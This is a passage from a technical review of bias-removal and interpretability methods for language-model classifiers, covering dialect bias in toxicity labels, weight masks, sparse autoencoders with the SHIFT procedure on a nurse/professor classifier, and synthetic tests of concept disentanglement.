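Like the discrete variables of Mercatali and Freitas, masks of ones and zeros need an approximation during training. The researchers keep a continuous score for each entry and set the entry to 1 if the score reaches a threshold and to 0 otherwise. They calculate the loss with this mask, then update each score using the gradient the loss would have if the entry could vary smoothly, which is called a straight-through estimate. For example, with a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.52 keeps a weight switched on. If the gradient is 0.4 and the learning rate is 0.1, the score falls to 0.48 and the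 weight switches off.

### Dialect bias in toxicity data

African American English is a set of dialects common among Black Americans, although many Black Americans don't use them and some other people do. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied how it affects toxicity labels in two large collections of tweets. Twitter accounts rarely state the owner's race, so they used a detector that estimates from a tweet's words how likely it is to be in African American English. This probability correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one collection and at 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the other.

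Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. One trained on the second collection wrongly flagged 26.0 percent of tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5 percent of tweets in the English typical of white users. Among tweets that annotators had not labeled unobjectionable, it wrongly labeled 4.2 percent of those in African American English as unobjectionable, compared with 30.5 percent of those in the English typical of white users.

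Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same kind of bias in all five Twitter datasets they tested. Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, still found it in most of the tools they examined.

Part of the bias comes from the annotators. Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. Workers given no further information said yes for 42.5 percent of the tweets in African American English, compared with 33.1 percent for workers who saw a note about the likely dialect. The 2021 study *Annotators with Attitudes* found a smaller effect from annotators' attitudes, with a correlation of 0.09 between scores on a scale of racist beliefs and ratings of posts in this dialect as racist.

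Zhang and colleagues used the second of the two collections. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) assembled it from tweets posted over eleven days in 2017 and described it in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*. Their instructions to annotators defined abusive language as strongly impolite, rude or hurtful language using profanity, including language that shows intense emotion. Nearly half of the annotators came from Venezuela and about a tenth from the United States. Many of them probably had little experience of a dialect in which swear words are often harmless.

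### Results on film reviews and tweets

Zhang and colleagues first tried the masks on film reviews, where the main task was to predict whether a review was positive. In their data, reviews of dramas tend to be positive and reviews of horror films negative. The researchers strengthened this link in the training set, which consisted of 42.5 percent positive drama reviews, 42.5 percent negative horror reviews and 7.5 percent each of the two other combinations. In the test set, each combination made up 25 percent. A model that predicted sentiment from genre alone would be right 85 percent of the time on the training set but only 50 percent on the test set.

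They sampled the tweets in the same way. Toxic tweets by Black authors and non-toxic tweets by white authors each made up 42.5 percent of the training set, and the other two combinations made up 7.5 percent each. The test set was again balanced. The researchers measured leakage with probes trained on balanced data, as Elazar and Goldberg had.

| Model | Sentiment accuracy | Genre leakage | Toxicity accuracy | Race leakage |
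|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without fine-tuning | 82.3 | 81.5 | 68.2 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 87.5 | 85.5 | 70.4 | 93.0 |
| Adversarial training | 86.8 | 80.3 | 70.2 | 67.0 |
| Autoencoder with BERT | 67.5 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 90.0 |
| Masked activations | 88.0 | 79.0 | 71.4 | 63.5 |
| Masked weights | 88.0 | 72.0 | 70.4 | 59.8 |

Fine-tuning raised race leakage from 76.8 to 93.0 percent, presumably because dialect predicted the training labels so well. Masked weights were as accurate as fine-tuning but leaked far less. Among the alternatives, adversarial training with gradient reversal came closest to the masked weights. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) had already used adversarial training to reduce false positives on African American English with little loss of performance.

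The film experiment also measured accuracy on the combination of sentiment and genre that each model handled worst. A low score suggests that the model relies on genre. The researchers varied the share of training reviews that went against their genre's trend.

| Reviews against the trend | Fine-tuned BERT | Adversarial training | Masked weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 69.3 | 72.0 | 77.0 |
| 25% | 72.0 | 76.8 | 80.5 |
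| 50% (no correlation) | 86.0 | 87.0 | 85.3 |

Masks helped most when the correlation was strong. When there was none, the masked model was slightly worse than the other two.

Zhang and colleagues tested for equalized odds on tweets by comparing true positive and true negative rates between Black and white authors. The masked models had smaller gaps in both rates than the alternatives, which tended to flag too many tweets by Black authors. The paper shows the gaps only in a bar chart, without figures.

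In another experiment, the researchers separated meaning from syntax without class labels. They paraphrased each sentence by translating it into Czech and back, and made a second version with the same structure but different content words. Masks separated the two properties at least as well as fine-tuning BERT on the same sentence triplets. The meaning mask kept more of BERT's upper layers, and the syntax mask kept more of the lower layers, which agrees with earlier findings about BERT.

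### Where the race labels came from

Zhang and colleagues say that the race labels come from the original dataset and were self-reported by the people who wrote the tweets. But Founta and colleagues describe no such information. They asked the annotators, not the tweets' writers, for their gender, age, income, education and nationality.

Other researchers who needed race or dialect labels for these tweets had to infer them. Sap and colleagues used the word-based detector, and so did *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks* (2022), a later attempt to remove bias from BERT. For *User-Level Race and Ethnicity Predictors from Twitter Text*, Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar (2018) collected self-reported race by surveying a different set of Twitter users, including 374 African Americans and 3,182 white people, but they did not collect toxicity labels.

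The leakage results also suggest that the labels were inferred. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar had up to 3,200 tweets from each user, and their best text-only model ranked an African American user above a user from another group 87 percent of the time. It is hard to believe that a probe could identify self-reported race from a single tweet with 93 percent accuracy, but that accuracy would be unsurprising if a program had assigned the labels from the tweet's words. "Race" in this experiment therefore most likely means dialect, as it did in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments.

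This hardly affects the claim that the masks separate toxicity from dialect, but it weakens the claim about fairness to Black users. In the survey data, Sap and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between the detector's output and self-reported African American identity. Equal error rates for two dialects therefore do not guarantee equal error rates for Black and white authors. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) reports that methods that reduced dialect bias did not reduce a model's tendency to rate tweets by Black authors as more toxic. The study predates the masks and so did not test them, but it is a reason for caution.

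### How far the fairness result holds

Race leakage of 59.8 percent is still almost ten points above chance. If a classifier flags one group more often than the other by a gap of g, a probe can use those flags to predict race with an accuracy of (1 + g) / 2, so this leakage would allow a gap of up to 19.6 percentage points. Half of each group's test tweets are toxic, so the gap in flagging is the average of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates. Both rates could therefore still be nearly 20 points higher for Black authors. The corresponding limit for the fine-tuned model is 86 points.

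Even these limits depend on the assumption that no better probe exists. The researchers used a small single-layer neural network, and trying several nonlinear probes, as Akbari and colleagues did, might recover more information from the masked vectors.

The training set also had a much stronger correlation between toxicity labels and the author's race than the original tweets did. Annotators labelled 43 percent of the original tweets by Black authors as toxic and 26 percent of those by white authors, a correlation of about 0.16. In the training set, the shares were 85 and 15 percent, a correlation of 0.7. Strengthening the correlation is a reasonable way to test whether a model relies on dialect, but it probably exaggerates how much the masks would help a company that trains on tweets in their original proportions. In the film experiment, the masks' advantage disappeared when there was no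 correlation.

Some of the benefit may come from the triplets rather than the masks. If x₀ is a toxic tweet by a Black author, which is a common combination in the data, then x₁ has to be a toxic tweet by a white author and x₂ a non-toxic tweet by a Black author, which are both rare combinations. When x₀ is drawn at random from the training set, about 62 percent of the tweets in the triplets come from the rare combinations, compared with 15 percent of the data. The model is therefore trained on many more tweets that go against the correlation between toxicity and dialect.

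Isolating the effect of the masks requires comparing them with a BERT fine-tuned on the same triplets. Zhang and colleagues did this in their experiment on meaning and syntax, and the masks did at least as well as fine-tuning. For films and tweets, they write only that the fine-tuned model minimizes "the loss" over BERT's weights, so it is unclear whether that loss included the triplets.

The test set has a more basic problem, because its toxicity labels come from the same annotators as the training labels. Suppose 20 of 100 African American English tweets labeled "toxic" are harmless to people who speak the dialect, while all 100 toxic labels for standard English are right. A classifier that judged every tweet correctly would then have a true positive rate of 80 percent for African American English and 100 percent for standard English. It would score as less fair than a classifier that copied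 the annotators' labels, mistakes included, which would have a rate of 100 percent for both.

### When toxicity depends on dialect

The harmless tweets in this example point to an objection to separating toxicity from dialect at all. The separation makes sense if a tweet's toxicity stays the same when its dialect changes, but the same word can be an insult in one dialect and mere emphasis in another. In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday". Sap and colleagues report that Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, gave the first sentence 95 percent and the second 6 percent.

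Word choice seems to cause much of the bias. In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) replaced swear words with milder words of similar meaning in about 6,000 tweets in African American English. BERT classifiers then labeled roughly 20 to 30 percent fewer of these tweets hateful, abusive or offensive. Differences in grammar had little effect. Some of the words that identify the dialect therefore also lead a classifier to flag a tweet.

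As a simplified example, suppose a classifier cannot take dialect into account. Suppose also that a word is an insult in standard English but harmless in African American English, and that four kinds of tweet are equally common.

| Tweet contains the word | Dialect | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Standard English | Yes |
| Yes | African American English | No |
| No | Standard English | No |
| No | African American English | No |

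A classifier that uses only whether the word appears must treat the first two kinds of tweet alike, so it gets at least a quarter of all tweets wrong. If it flags the word, every error affects speakers of African American English. Removing dialect information from the classifier would cause the harm that separating dialect from toxicity is meant to prevent.

The best reply is that only the final toxicity vector has to be free of dialect. A network can use dialect to interpret a word and then leave dialect out of its output. In the example, the toxicity vector could be a single number, 1 for the first kind of tweet and 0 for the others. A classifier using that number would treat harmless tweets in both dialects alike and make no errors. The masks allow this because the toxicity subnetwork receives its input from BERT's lower layers, which still contain information about dialect.

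But the reply works only if the labels are right. If annotators mark the harmless use of the word as toxic, training doesn't teach the network the difference. The triplet loss makes this worse by pulling the vector of a mislabelled greeting towards the vectors of real insults. Showing annotators the likely dialect should help. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* explores an automatic correction, which translates tweets labelled toxic into the majority dialect and relabels them if a classifier rates the translations as harmless.

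Better labels would still leave some tweets ambiguous. A racial slur that Black speakers have reclaimed can be friendly among them and offensive from anyone else, and the text may not reveal who wrote it. Harris and colleagues suggest that classifiers should perhaps take into account the speaker's identity or the context. A moderator might need to know the author's race to judge such a tweet correctly, although the decision was supposed to ignore race. An inspector also could not determine whether a classifier is fair by changing a tweet's dialect and checking whether the output changes, because a classifier that interprets the dialect correctly would sometimes have to change its output too.

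## Sparse autoencoders and a job classifier that relied on gender

Zhang and colleagues could build triplets for their masks because they knew in advance that they wanted to separate toxicity from dialect. Someone inspecting a finished hiring model may not know which properties to look for. A sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained on the finished model's activations, lets them search without specifying those properties first. It expresses each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large set, and people then work out what a feature stands for from the texts that activate it.

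In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to a classifier that had learned to tell nurses from professors by their gender. They found the features behind this shortcut and switched them off. After some retraining, the classifier was about as accurate as one trained on balanced data.

### Rewriting a vector as a few features

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature strengths, f = ReLU(Wx + c), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each feature i has a fixed direction vᵢ of length 1. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results to a constant vector b:

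x̂ = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b

Training needs no labels. It minimizes

loss = ‖x − x̂‖ + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The first term is the distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second term penalizes each active feature in proportion to its strength, so most strengths end up at zero.

Marks and colleagues worked with Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters whose activation vectors have 512 numbers. They gave each autoencoder 32,768 features, 64 times the length of the activation vector, and trained it on about 2 billion tokens of general text with λ = 0.1. In the vectors that pass from one layer to the next, an average of 54 to 108 features were active per token, depending on the layer.

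The autoencoder uses more features than the vector has numbers because of a hypothesis called superposition. Under this hypothesis, a network can represent more properties than it has coordinates by giving them overlapping directions. For example, vectors of two numbers could represent three properties, with nursing in the direction (1, 0), science in (0, 1), and the presence of a woman in (0.6, 0.8). If a text about a woman produces the vector (1.2, 1.6), the autoencoder could rebuild it exactly as either 2 units of "woman" or 1.2 units of nursing plus 1.6 of science. The strengths add up to 2 in the first case and 2.8 in the second, so the loss is lower for the first description, which is the correct one.

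A text about a female nurse produces (1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8). Switching off the "woman" feature subtracts (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (1, 0), which represents only nursing. Deleting a coordinate could not produce this result, because both properties contribute to the first coordinate.

The same loss can also be lower for a wrong description. A text about nursing and science that mentions no woman produces (1, 1). The correct description has a loss of 2, but 1.25 units of "woman" plus 0.25 of nursing also give (1, 1), with a loss of 1.5. Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions, so their directions can overlap much less than in this example, but a feature can still be active when the property in its label is absent.

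### How this differs from training a disentangled model

The autoencoders, adversaries and masks in the earlier sections change how a model encodes text, and most need labels or matched examples for the property in question. A sparse autoencoder does not change the model's weights, so researchers can apply it to a model already in use. They can also use it to find properties that nobody had thought to label.

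Locatello and colleagues proved that separating factors without labels requires assumptions, and the main assumption behind sparse autoencoders is sparsity. If dialect and joking are each absent from most texts, a plot of the two looks like a cross rather than a round cloud, and rotating the cross moves it off the axes. Training for sparsity therefore tends to favor the original factors over mixtures of them. It doesn't guarantee that the resulting features match human concepts, or that each concept has a single feature. Mueller and colleagues found that concepts are generally spread over several features.

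The rewriting also loses information. Marks and colleagues report that their autoencoders failed to capture 1 to 15 percent of the variance in the activations. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer made a language model predict text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power.

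Marks and colleagues avoid this damage by adding the missing part, x − x̂, back to the rebuilt vector. The model then behaves exactly as before until they switch off a feature. But nobody can interpret the part they add back, so they can't check it for information about gender.

### A classifier trained on male professors and female nurses

Marks and colleagues took the biographies from Bias in Bios and built a training set in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The film reviews and tweets used to test the masks had at least a few examples that went against the correlation, but this set had none, so it couldn't show whether the classifier was supposed to learn profession or gender.

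The classifier averaged the activations from Pythia-70M's second-to-last layer over the biography and applied linear weights to the result. A procedure called SHIFT was then used to correct the classifier.

1. They estimated how much each feature contributed to the classifier's correct answers on the training set.
2. They inspected the features with the largest effects and judged whether each was relevant to the profession.
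3. They set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model ran.
4. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear weights on the same biased biographies with those features still off.

A feature's effect is the change in the classifier's loss when the feature is set to zero. Measuring this directly would mean rerunning the model for each of several hundred thousand features, so Marks and colleagues estimated it from the gradient. If a feature has a strength of 2 and each additional unit lowers the loss by 0.3, setting it to zero should raise the loss by about 0.6. Because the gradient can change as the strength falls, they averaged it over ten points between the current strength and zero.

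This left 67 features to examine. For each one, the researchers looked at the passages of general text that activated it most and at the words whose probabilities changed most when the feature was turned off. One feature responded to "RN" and "nurse", so they kept it. Another responded to words about women in women's biographies and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely, so they removed it. Many others detected gendered pronouns or names. In total, they judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant.

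They tested the result on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The gender column in the table shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender if "nurse" counts as "woman" and "professor" as "man". A score of 50 percent means the answers are unrelated to gender.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
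| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The original classifier mostly detected gender. Since the four groups are the same size, its scores imply that it was right about 99 percent of the time for male professors and female nurses, but only about 24 percent of the time for female professors and male nurses. It labelled women as nurses 75 percentage points more often than men, although half of the women and half of the men were nurses. Switching off the 55 features reduced this demographic parity gap to 8 points, and retraining reduced it to 4.

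Marks and colleagues also tested concept bottleneck probing, which doesn't use a sparse autoencoder. They listed 20 words connected with the two professions, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and measured how similar each biography's vector was to each word's vector. They then trained a new classifier on only these 20 similarities. It did much better than the original classifier but worse than SHIFT.

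For the two rows with gender labels, the researchers used the balanced set to pick the 55 neurons (single coordinates of the model's activations) or the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. Even with these labels, removing neurons helped far less than removing features. The person who chose features by reading them, without gender labels, got results as good on average as choosing them with labels, and apparently better for the worst group. But the worst-group accuracy of 62.9 percent for features chosen with labels is inconsistent with the other two figures in its row, because together they would require another group of the same size to be more than 100 percent accurate. The comparison for the worst group is therefore doubtful.

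Neurons were also hard to interpret. One responded to the beginnings and ends of sentences and to words with capital letters or digits. Annotators rated interpretability from 0 to 100, and the most influential neurons for this task averaged 36.0, compared with 81.5 for the most influential features. The annotators were machine learning researchers from an online community interested in AI safety, so other people might find the features less clear.

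Unlike a probe, SHIFT can show that a classifier uses gender, because switching the features off changes the classifier's decisions. It doesn't show that gender is gone from the vectors. Marks and colleagues measured the classifier's decisions but did not train a new probe to look for remaining traces, which Elazar and Goldberg did after adversarial training.

The test is also easy in some respects. English biographies mark gender with "he" and "she", and nurses and professors have distinctive vocabularies. An applicant's race usually has no such marker, and a later search for race features in a mortgage model failed.

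### Replacing the human judge, and moving to larger models

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into a test for grading autoencoders. Developers had mostly graded them by how few features they use and how well they preserve the model's predictions, which says little about whether a person can find and remove a concept. The new score is

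score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

With the figures from the biography experiment, SHIFT without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

To grade many autoencoders quickly, Karvonen and colleagues replaced the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave the model the five passages that activated each feature most and the five words that the feature promoted most, and the model rated from 0 to 4 how closely the feature related to each concept. The researchers compared its ratings with their own on 60 examples. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement beyond chance was 0.58 for profession and only 0.44 for gender, even after they adjusted the instructions to improve it. The model tended to miss features related to a concept.

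These errors matter less for ranking autoencoders than for auditing a classifier. Scores with and without the language model's filter had a correlation of 0.81, so a developer can skip the filter and still get a similar ranking, but an inspector who has to explain why a particular feature was removed still needs it. In the test, autoencoders that keep only the k strongest features, or only those above a learned threshold, outperformed the standard design described above.

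Karvonen and colleagues added a second test for data without a built-in shortcut. It trains a probe for each of several related classes, switches off the features most relevant to one class, and checks whether that probe gets worse while the others stay the same. The designs that did better in the first test also did better in this one, but at different levels of sparsity, so there may be no autoencoder that is best for every inspection.

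Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the biography experiment on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2, a family of open models from Google. They also tested their own method, CircuitLasso, which fits a linear regression from the features of one layer to the label, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. A person then reads the features with large weights. For the larger model, CircuitLasso selected features in 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT. These times exclude the reading, and a person still had to read 59 features, compared with 71 for SHIFT.

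| Method | 2B: profession | 2B: worst group | 9B: profession | 9B: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 69.6 | 4.1 | 70.8 | 23.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 90.1 | 86.8 | 94.7 | 91.5 |
| SHIFT | 72.8 | 43.7 | 77.1 | 67.9 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 94.2 | 92.4 | 96.0 | 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 95.1 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 91.5 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 95.1 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 90.5 |

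The paper's Pythia-70M figures for the original classifier, concept bottleneck probing and SHIFT are identical to those of Marks and colleagues, so Yin and colleagues probably copied them. The new evidence is therefore in the Gemma results.

Switching off features was not enough on these models. On the smaller one, SHIFT without retraining raised profession accuracy by only about 3 points and left accuracy at 43.7 percent for one of the two groups that went against the training pattern. Gender was no longer the main problem, because the classifier's answers matched it only 51.6 percent of the time. If the four groups were the same size, the scores imply that the classifier was right about 99 percent of the time on the other group that went against the pattern. It was probably now assigning one of the two professions to too many people of both genders. Retraining the linear weights can correct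 that, and it raised accuracy for the worst group to 92.4 percent.

SHIFT's advantage over the simple word list also shrank on the larger model. On Pythia-70M, SHIFT with retraining beat concept bottleneck probing by 9.8 points on profession and 21.3 on the worst group. On the 9-billion-parameter model, it was 1.3 points better on profession and 1.2 points worse on the worst group. An employer who knows which words matter for a job may therefore get most of the benefit without an autoencoder. But the word list doesn't show what the original classifier relied on, which an inspector needs to know.

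### Inspecting what a set of novels taught a model

An inspector can also use sparse autoencoders to study what a model has learned from its training text. For *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a small language model from scratch on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen, the Brontë sisters and George Eliot. The researchers knew every book in the training text, which is impossible with commercial models because they learn from more text than anyone could read.

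They trained a sparse autoencoder for each of the model's eight layers and wrote 665 short prompts about eleven concepts, including male and female gender, marriage, class and duty. A prompt could carry several labels. "His wife", for instance, counted as male, female and marriage. For each feature and concept, they computed

ΔP = P(active | concept present) − P(active | concept absent)

A feature that is active for 60 percent of the prompts about marriage and 10 percent of the others has a ΔP of 0.5. The researchers kept features with a positive ΔP and ranked each feature's concepts by average precision. Average precision is 1 if the feature is stronger on every prompt with the concept than on any prompt without it.

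The number of features that responded selectively to a concept rose from 4 in the first layer to 147 in the seventh. Gender and kinship were the most prominent themes. Most features were weak detectors, with an average precision of about 0.22 to 0.27 depending on the layer, although a few exceeded 0.55. They were also not very specific, since in the last layer the second-best concept for a typical feature scored about three-quarters as high as the best one. A feature labelled "marriage" might therefore respond almost as well to family, partly because the prompts combine the concepts.

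This is useful for seeing which concepts a model associates with each other, but it is weaker evidence about the novels. A model trained on other English text would probably also have features for men, women and families, so an inspector would have to compare several corpora to find out what is specific to these books. A feature that responds to both women and marriage may reflect a stereotype, or only that many of the prompts and plots are about women who marry.

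### When people choose the wrong features

SHIFT depends on someone recognizing which features to remove, and an earlier study shows how this can go wrong. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, used people's judgments to decide which features to switch off in small convolutional networks, text classifiers that detect short phrases. Each classifier had 30 features. For each feature, ten crowdworkers saw a cloud of the phrases that activated it and chose the class the phrases were relevant to. If the majority did not pick the class that the feature supported, the researchers switched it off. They then retrained the final layer.

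To measure gender bias, they compared the error rates for texts that mention men and texts that mention women with the overall error rate, then added the two absolute differences. For example, if the false positive rate is 10 percent overall, 6 percent for men and 16 percent for women, the score is 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10. The tasks included telling surgeons from nurses by their biographies and detecting abusive tweets.

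| Task and type of error | Original | Crowd's choices | One annotator's stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, false positives | 0.250 | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| Biographies, false negatives | 0.338 | 0.149 | 0.085 |
| Abusive tweets, false positives | 0.232 | 0.303 | 0.205 |
| Abusive tweets, false negatives | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.184 |

The crowd's choices reduced bias on the biographies but increased it on the tweets. Bias also rose when the researchers tested the tweet classifiers on Wikipedia comments. The instructions told the workers not to treat gendered words as evidence for a class. However, many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible", and the workers kept them because they looked relevant to abuse. Retraining without 12 of the 30 features may have given these mixed features more weight.

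Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues then asked one annotator to remove every feature whose main phrases contained a gendered word, even if the feature also detected abuse. This reduced bias on the tweets, but it removed 18 of the 30 features and lowered the classifier's F1 score from 0.783 to 0.743. On the Wikipedia comments, the gap in false positives stayed about the same.

Sparse autoencoders should make such choices easier, because "girls" and "terrible" can activate separate features. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggested combining their method with disentangled representations. But people must still decide which features are relevant. Two people inspecting a nursing classifier could reasonably disagree about a feature for midwifery, which describes a job and also correlates with gender. Marks and colleagues decided for themselves which 55 features to remove and did not test whether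 other people would remove the same ones.

### Readable features and useful features

Choosing features that are easy to interpret also does not guarantee that they control the model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They scored interpretability by having a language model describe a feature and then predict which new texts would activate it. They scored usefulness by steering, which here means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations while it writes. A second judge rated whether the text contained the concept, followed the instructions and was fluent.

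The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable of two autoencoders was also better for steering in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much they changed the model's confidence about the next word. This improved steering by 52.5 percent over the best earlier selection method, but the correlation with interpretability disappeared. These results don't contradict the biography experiment, because making a model write about a concept is a different task from removing a concept from a classifier. But they suggest that an inspector should test what a feature does even if its label seems obvious.

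By then, some of the researchers who had worked most on sparse autoencoders were losing confidence in them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had published a post on negative results from using them on practical tasks. In December 2025, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them.

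Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now prioritises work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring a model's activations and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. This doesn't mean abandoning features, and a fairness audit is the kind of specific problem both teams now favour. But an inspector can no longer count on these teams to produce a complete dictionary of a large model's features.

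The Jacobian lens is another tool for reading concepts from a model's intermediate layers, and it requires no sparse autoencoder. It works by averaging how small changes in the activations affect later computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version in *Circuits Updates*.

A more radical proposal is to go back to neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the AI company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and can now understand most neurons directly, even in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. It conflicts with the results of Marks and colleagues, who found almost none of the relevant neurons in Pythia-70M interpretable, but that model is much smaller. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that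 nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether the result holds for their models, because the designs are secret. If it does, an inspector could skip the autoencoder and its reconstruction errors, but would still have to decide which neurons a hiring model should not use.

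## A test of whether separate features can be changed separately

An inspector who switches off a gender feature wants to remove gender information from the model and leave everything else unchanged. Marks and colleagues could check this for their nurse classifier because they had balanced biographies with known professions. Ordinary text rarely has labels for all the other properties that might change. Mueller and colleagues therefore generated sentences with known properties, and tested what features respond to and what happens when those features are changed.

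### Sentences with four known properties

A grammar with randomly chosen rules and words produced about 382,000 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. Each sentence has labels for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other), which makes eleven values in all. For instance, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labelled active, present, positive and science.

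The grammar also let the researchers set the correlation between two properties. In the main experiments, they raised the correlation between a sentence being about science and being positive from 0 to 1. When two yes-or-no properties each occur in half of the texts, they agree in 75 percent of texts at a correlation of 0.5 and in 95 percent at 0.9. In the tweets that Zhang and colleagues used to train their masks, the correlation between toxicity and race was 0.7.

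The researchers ran the sentences through two unmodified language models, Pythia-70M and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2, and trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations. These included the standard design and Top-K, which keeps only the strongest features. They also included SpADE, which makes weaker assumptions about how concepts are arranged in the activation space, and sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from the difference between the activations of two sentences. For comparison, the researchers also used public autoencoders trained on ordinary text and linear probes trained on the labels.

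### Reading the concepts

In the reading test, the researchers found the feature that correlated most with each value in the training data. They then measured its correlation with that value on test sentences in which the four concepts were independent. The mean correlation coefficient is the average of these correlations over all concepts, and a perfect score is 1. The paper plots the scores without giving exact numbers, but the supervised probes scored much higher than the autoencoders, which fell far short of 1. Shift autoencoders scored highest among the autoencoders on Pythia but did not beat the public ones on Gemma.

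Probes and SpADE kept roughly the same scores up to a correlation of 0.5, but above that most methods got worse, including the probes. Shift autoencoders did not get worse until the correlation reached 1, where science sentences no longer provide any evidence to distinguish the two concepts. When the researchers correlated the past tense with the passive voice instead, the probes' scores dropped sharply at 0.9.

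These correlations were in the data used to train the autoencoders and probes, and an inspector can choose those data. The public autoencoders did about as well as the best ones trained on the artificial sentences. Someone auditing a hiring model with a skewed set of applications may therefore do better to use an autoencoder trained on broad text, as Marks and colleagues did.

Most features responded to one concept, but concepts were spread across several features (low completeness), so single features correlated only moderately with them. A probe could recover every concept from the full set of features (high informativeness). About ten features per concept were enough for most designs, but with the standard design the probe was still improving at fifty.

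One reason may be that the standard autoencoders were hardly sparse. On Pythia, only 54 percent of their feature strengths were zero, compared with 98 percent for Top-K and 99.8 percent for the public autoencoder.

The sentences also make domain and sentiment easy to read. The grammar uses "the evil sorcerer" as a subject only in negative fantasy sentences, so a feature that detects the phrase identifies both. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) warns that a probe can score well by memorizing words. Researchers therefore sometimes give words random labels and check how well the probe learns those.

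### Steering one concept and measuring the others

For the steering test, Mueller and colleagues took the top feature for a value such as "science" and set it to five times its highest strength in the training data. Probes on the model's last layer then measured how the probabilities of all eleven values changed. Two scores summarize the results, where an effect is the absolute change in a value's log probability:

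- selectivity = effect of a feature on its own value / sum of its effects on the values of other concepts
- independence = effect of a value's own feature on it / sum of the effects that features for other concepts have on it

Both sums leave out values of the same concept, because a text that becomes more positive has to become less negative.

Suppose the science feature changes the log probability of "science" by 3 and the seven values of voice, tense and sentiment by a total of 10. Its selectivity is 3/10, or 0.3, and the average side effect is about 1.4, nearly half the intended effect. A feature that changed all eight values equally would have a selectivity of 1/7, or about 0.14.

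The table gives the average scores, with the best single score in brackets.

| Autoencoder and training correlation | Selectivity: Pythia | Selectivity: Gemma | Independence: Pythia | Independence: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 0.1 | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.25 (1.16) | 0.31 (0.48) | 0.21 (0.47) |
| Standard, 0.9 | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.25 (1.06) | 0.30 (0.50) | 0.23 (0.62) |
| Top-K, 0.1 | 0.27 (0.74) | 0.25 (1.21) | 0.29 (0.76) | 0.21 (0.75) |
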